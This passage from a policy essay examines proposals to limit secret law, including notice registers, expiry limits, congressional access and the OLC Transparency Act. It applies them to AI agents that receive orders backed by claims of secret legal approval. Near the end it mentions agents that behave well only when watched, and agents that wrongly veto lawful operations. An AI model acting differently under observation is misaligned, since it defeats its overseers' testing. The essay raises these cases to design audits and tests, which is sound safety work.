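Manes found that existing law gives the executive branch enormous discretion to keep law secret, and he proposed a framework statute to limit that discretion. Dakota Rudesill, the law professor who counted the classified annexes, set out detailed rules in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*. Goitein borrowed some of those rules and tightened others.

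| | Rudesill | Goitein |
|---|---|---|
| What may be secret | Only law that stays within public law as people understand it. It may limit government power but not expand it | No pure legal analysis, and no interpretation that frees the executive from a statute or lacks support in public case law |
| Notice | An entry in the Federal Register for each unpublished legal authority | A public index giving at least the date and subject |
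| Expiry | Four years, for instance, unless current officials renew it | Four years, with at most two renewals, each by unanimous vote of a panel from several agencies |
| Who else can read it | Congress, and a corps of cleared career lawyers in all three branches | Congress, inspectors general, and courts hearing related cases |

Rudesill's rule that public law prevails contradicts the claim that an agent must accept a secret interpretation. Goitein thinks the rule is sound in theory but weak in practice, because lawyers who write secret opinions rarely admit that they are departing from the statute and instead say that the statute doesn't apply or means something else. Her objection is weaker if someone other than the drafter applies the rule, as an AI agent could. Secret law can forbid government action, as Judge Bates's 2011 ruling did, so the agent could accept an unverified claim that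 secret law forbids an order, but not an unverified claim that secret law permits one.

The rule gives little guidance where public law is unsettled. Goitein cites law professor Orin Kerr's proposal that judges should read ambiguous surveillance powers narrowly, in favour of the individual. An agent could adopt that as a default for the two hundred files, but it wouldn't help with the boat strikes, which raise questions about war powers.

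Goitein's proposed limits on content are meant to stop the government from issuing secret interpretations at will. An agency that wanted to keep one secret would have to persuade a panel drawn from several agencies that disclosure was highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or significant economic damage. An existing panel of this kind hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents, and by 2016 about 75 percent of those appeals had succeeded. Steven Aftergood, an advocate of government transparency, says this is because the panel's members have no stake in one another's bureaucratic secrets.

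Under Goitein's case-law test, OLC could not have kept its 2002 reading of the torture statute secret, because no court had ever interpreted that statute. The test would also bar secrecy for harmless opinions on new questions, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. A larger weakness is that Goitein expects the president to make most of these changes by revising the executive order on classification, which would be easier to evade than a statute. A later president could revoke the changes or, if OLC is right about executive orders, ignore them without telling anyone.

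Public notice would do the most to expose officers who bluff. Rudesill's sample entry lists the issuing office, the subject, the agencies concerned, and the dates the authority takes effect and expires. An agent could look for an entry under "Surveillance" that named the officer's agency and was still in force. If it found none, it would know that the approval was informal, expired or invented. Finding one wouldn't settle whether the opinion covered files on citizens, but the agent could ask someone to check the entry's index number. The agent needs no security clearance for this, and the government reveals very little. The register would also stop an office from quietly redrafting an opinion until an agent accepted it.

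Expiry dates matter less to the argument, because a government that wants permission today won't mind that it lapses in four years. Goitein also cites the law professor Emily Berman, who observes that legislators usually renew expiring national security laws automatically. Goitein would therefore cap renewals so that no law could stay secret for more than 12 years. An agent would benefit mainly from having a clear date after which it should stop relying on an old opinion.

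The boat memo was a rough test of giving Congress access. The ACLU reports that members and their staffs could read it from mid-November 2025, about ten weeks after the first strike. The strikes continued for at least another year. Access let members criticise the memo's reasoning in general terms, but they lacked the votes to stop the campaign.

Congress could act without settling the argument over the memo. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that a unified Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence authorisation act. An explicit ban would give every agent a published rule with little room for reinterpretation. OLC could still write a secret opinion calling the ban unconstitutional, but Goitein would require the government to publish such opinions.

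Rudesill later endorsed a more direct bill, the DOJ OLC Transparency Act, in Just Security's *Congress Must Heed Koh's Call to Surface Secret Law*. The bill would require prompt publication of all future OLC opinions and set up a process for releasing old ones. This would remove most of the problem for opinions like the boat memo, but not for presidential directives, agency memoranda or Congress's own classified annexes. Writing after the 2024 election, Rudesill saw little immediate hope that Congress would act.

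### Conditions on the agents themselves

Congress could also regulate the agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that institutions could require AI systems to justify how they interpret instructions that bear on safety, such as those involving privacy law. For each doubtful order, a government agent could log which published law it consulted, who claimed approval and what facts it assumed. Even if the agent complied, an investigator could later use the log to reconstruct who said what. But agencies rarely review classified material for release before it is 25 years old, so an inspector general would have to read the logs while they still mattered.

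An agent that doubted an order could send it to a member of Rudesill's proposed corps of cleared lawyers, who could read and test the opinion behind it and wouldn't work for the agency that wanted to act. The same lawyer could quickly confirm that an operation was lawful, which would reduce the risk of wrongful vetoes. The corps would need lawyers on duty at all hours, and agents would have to refer few enough orders for them to handle.

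Neither measure helps if the agency can choose an agent that never has doubts. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that government agents pass a test of law-following before deployment. The test should include true and false claims of secret approval, so that an agent couldn't pass by believing every claim or ignoring every claim. Someone outside the agency would have to run it, for the same reason that the Pentagon is a poor judge of refusal rates. They would also have to repeat it whenever the developer retrained the model or the agency changed the model's instructions. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching could still pass, so the inspector general would also need to check what it did on the classified network after deployment.
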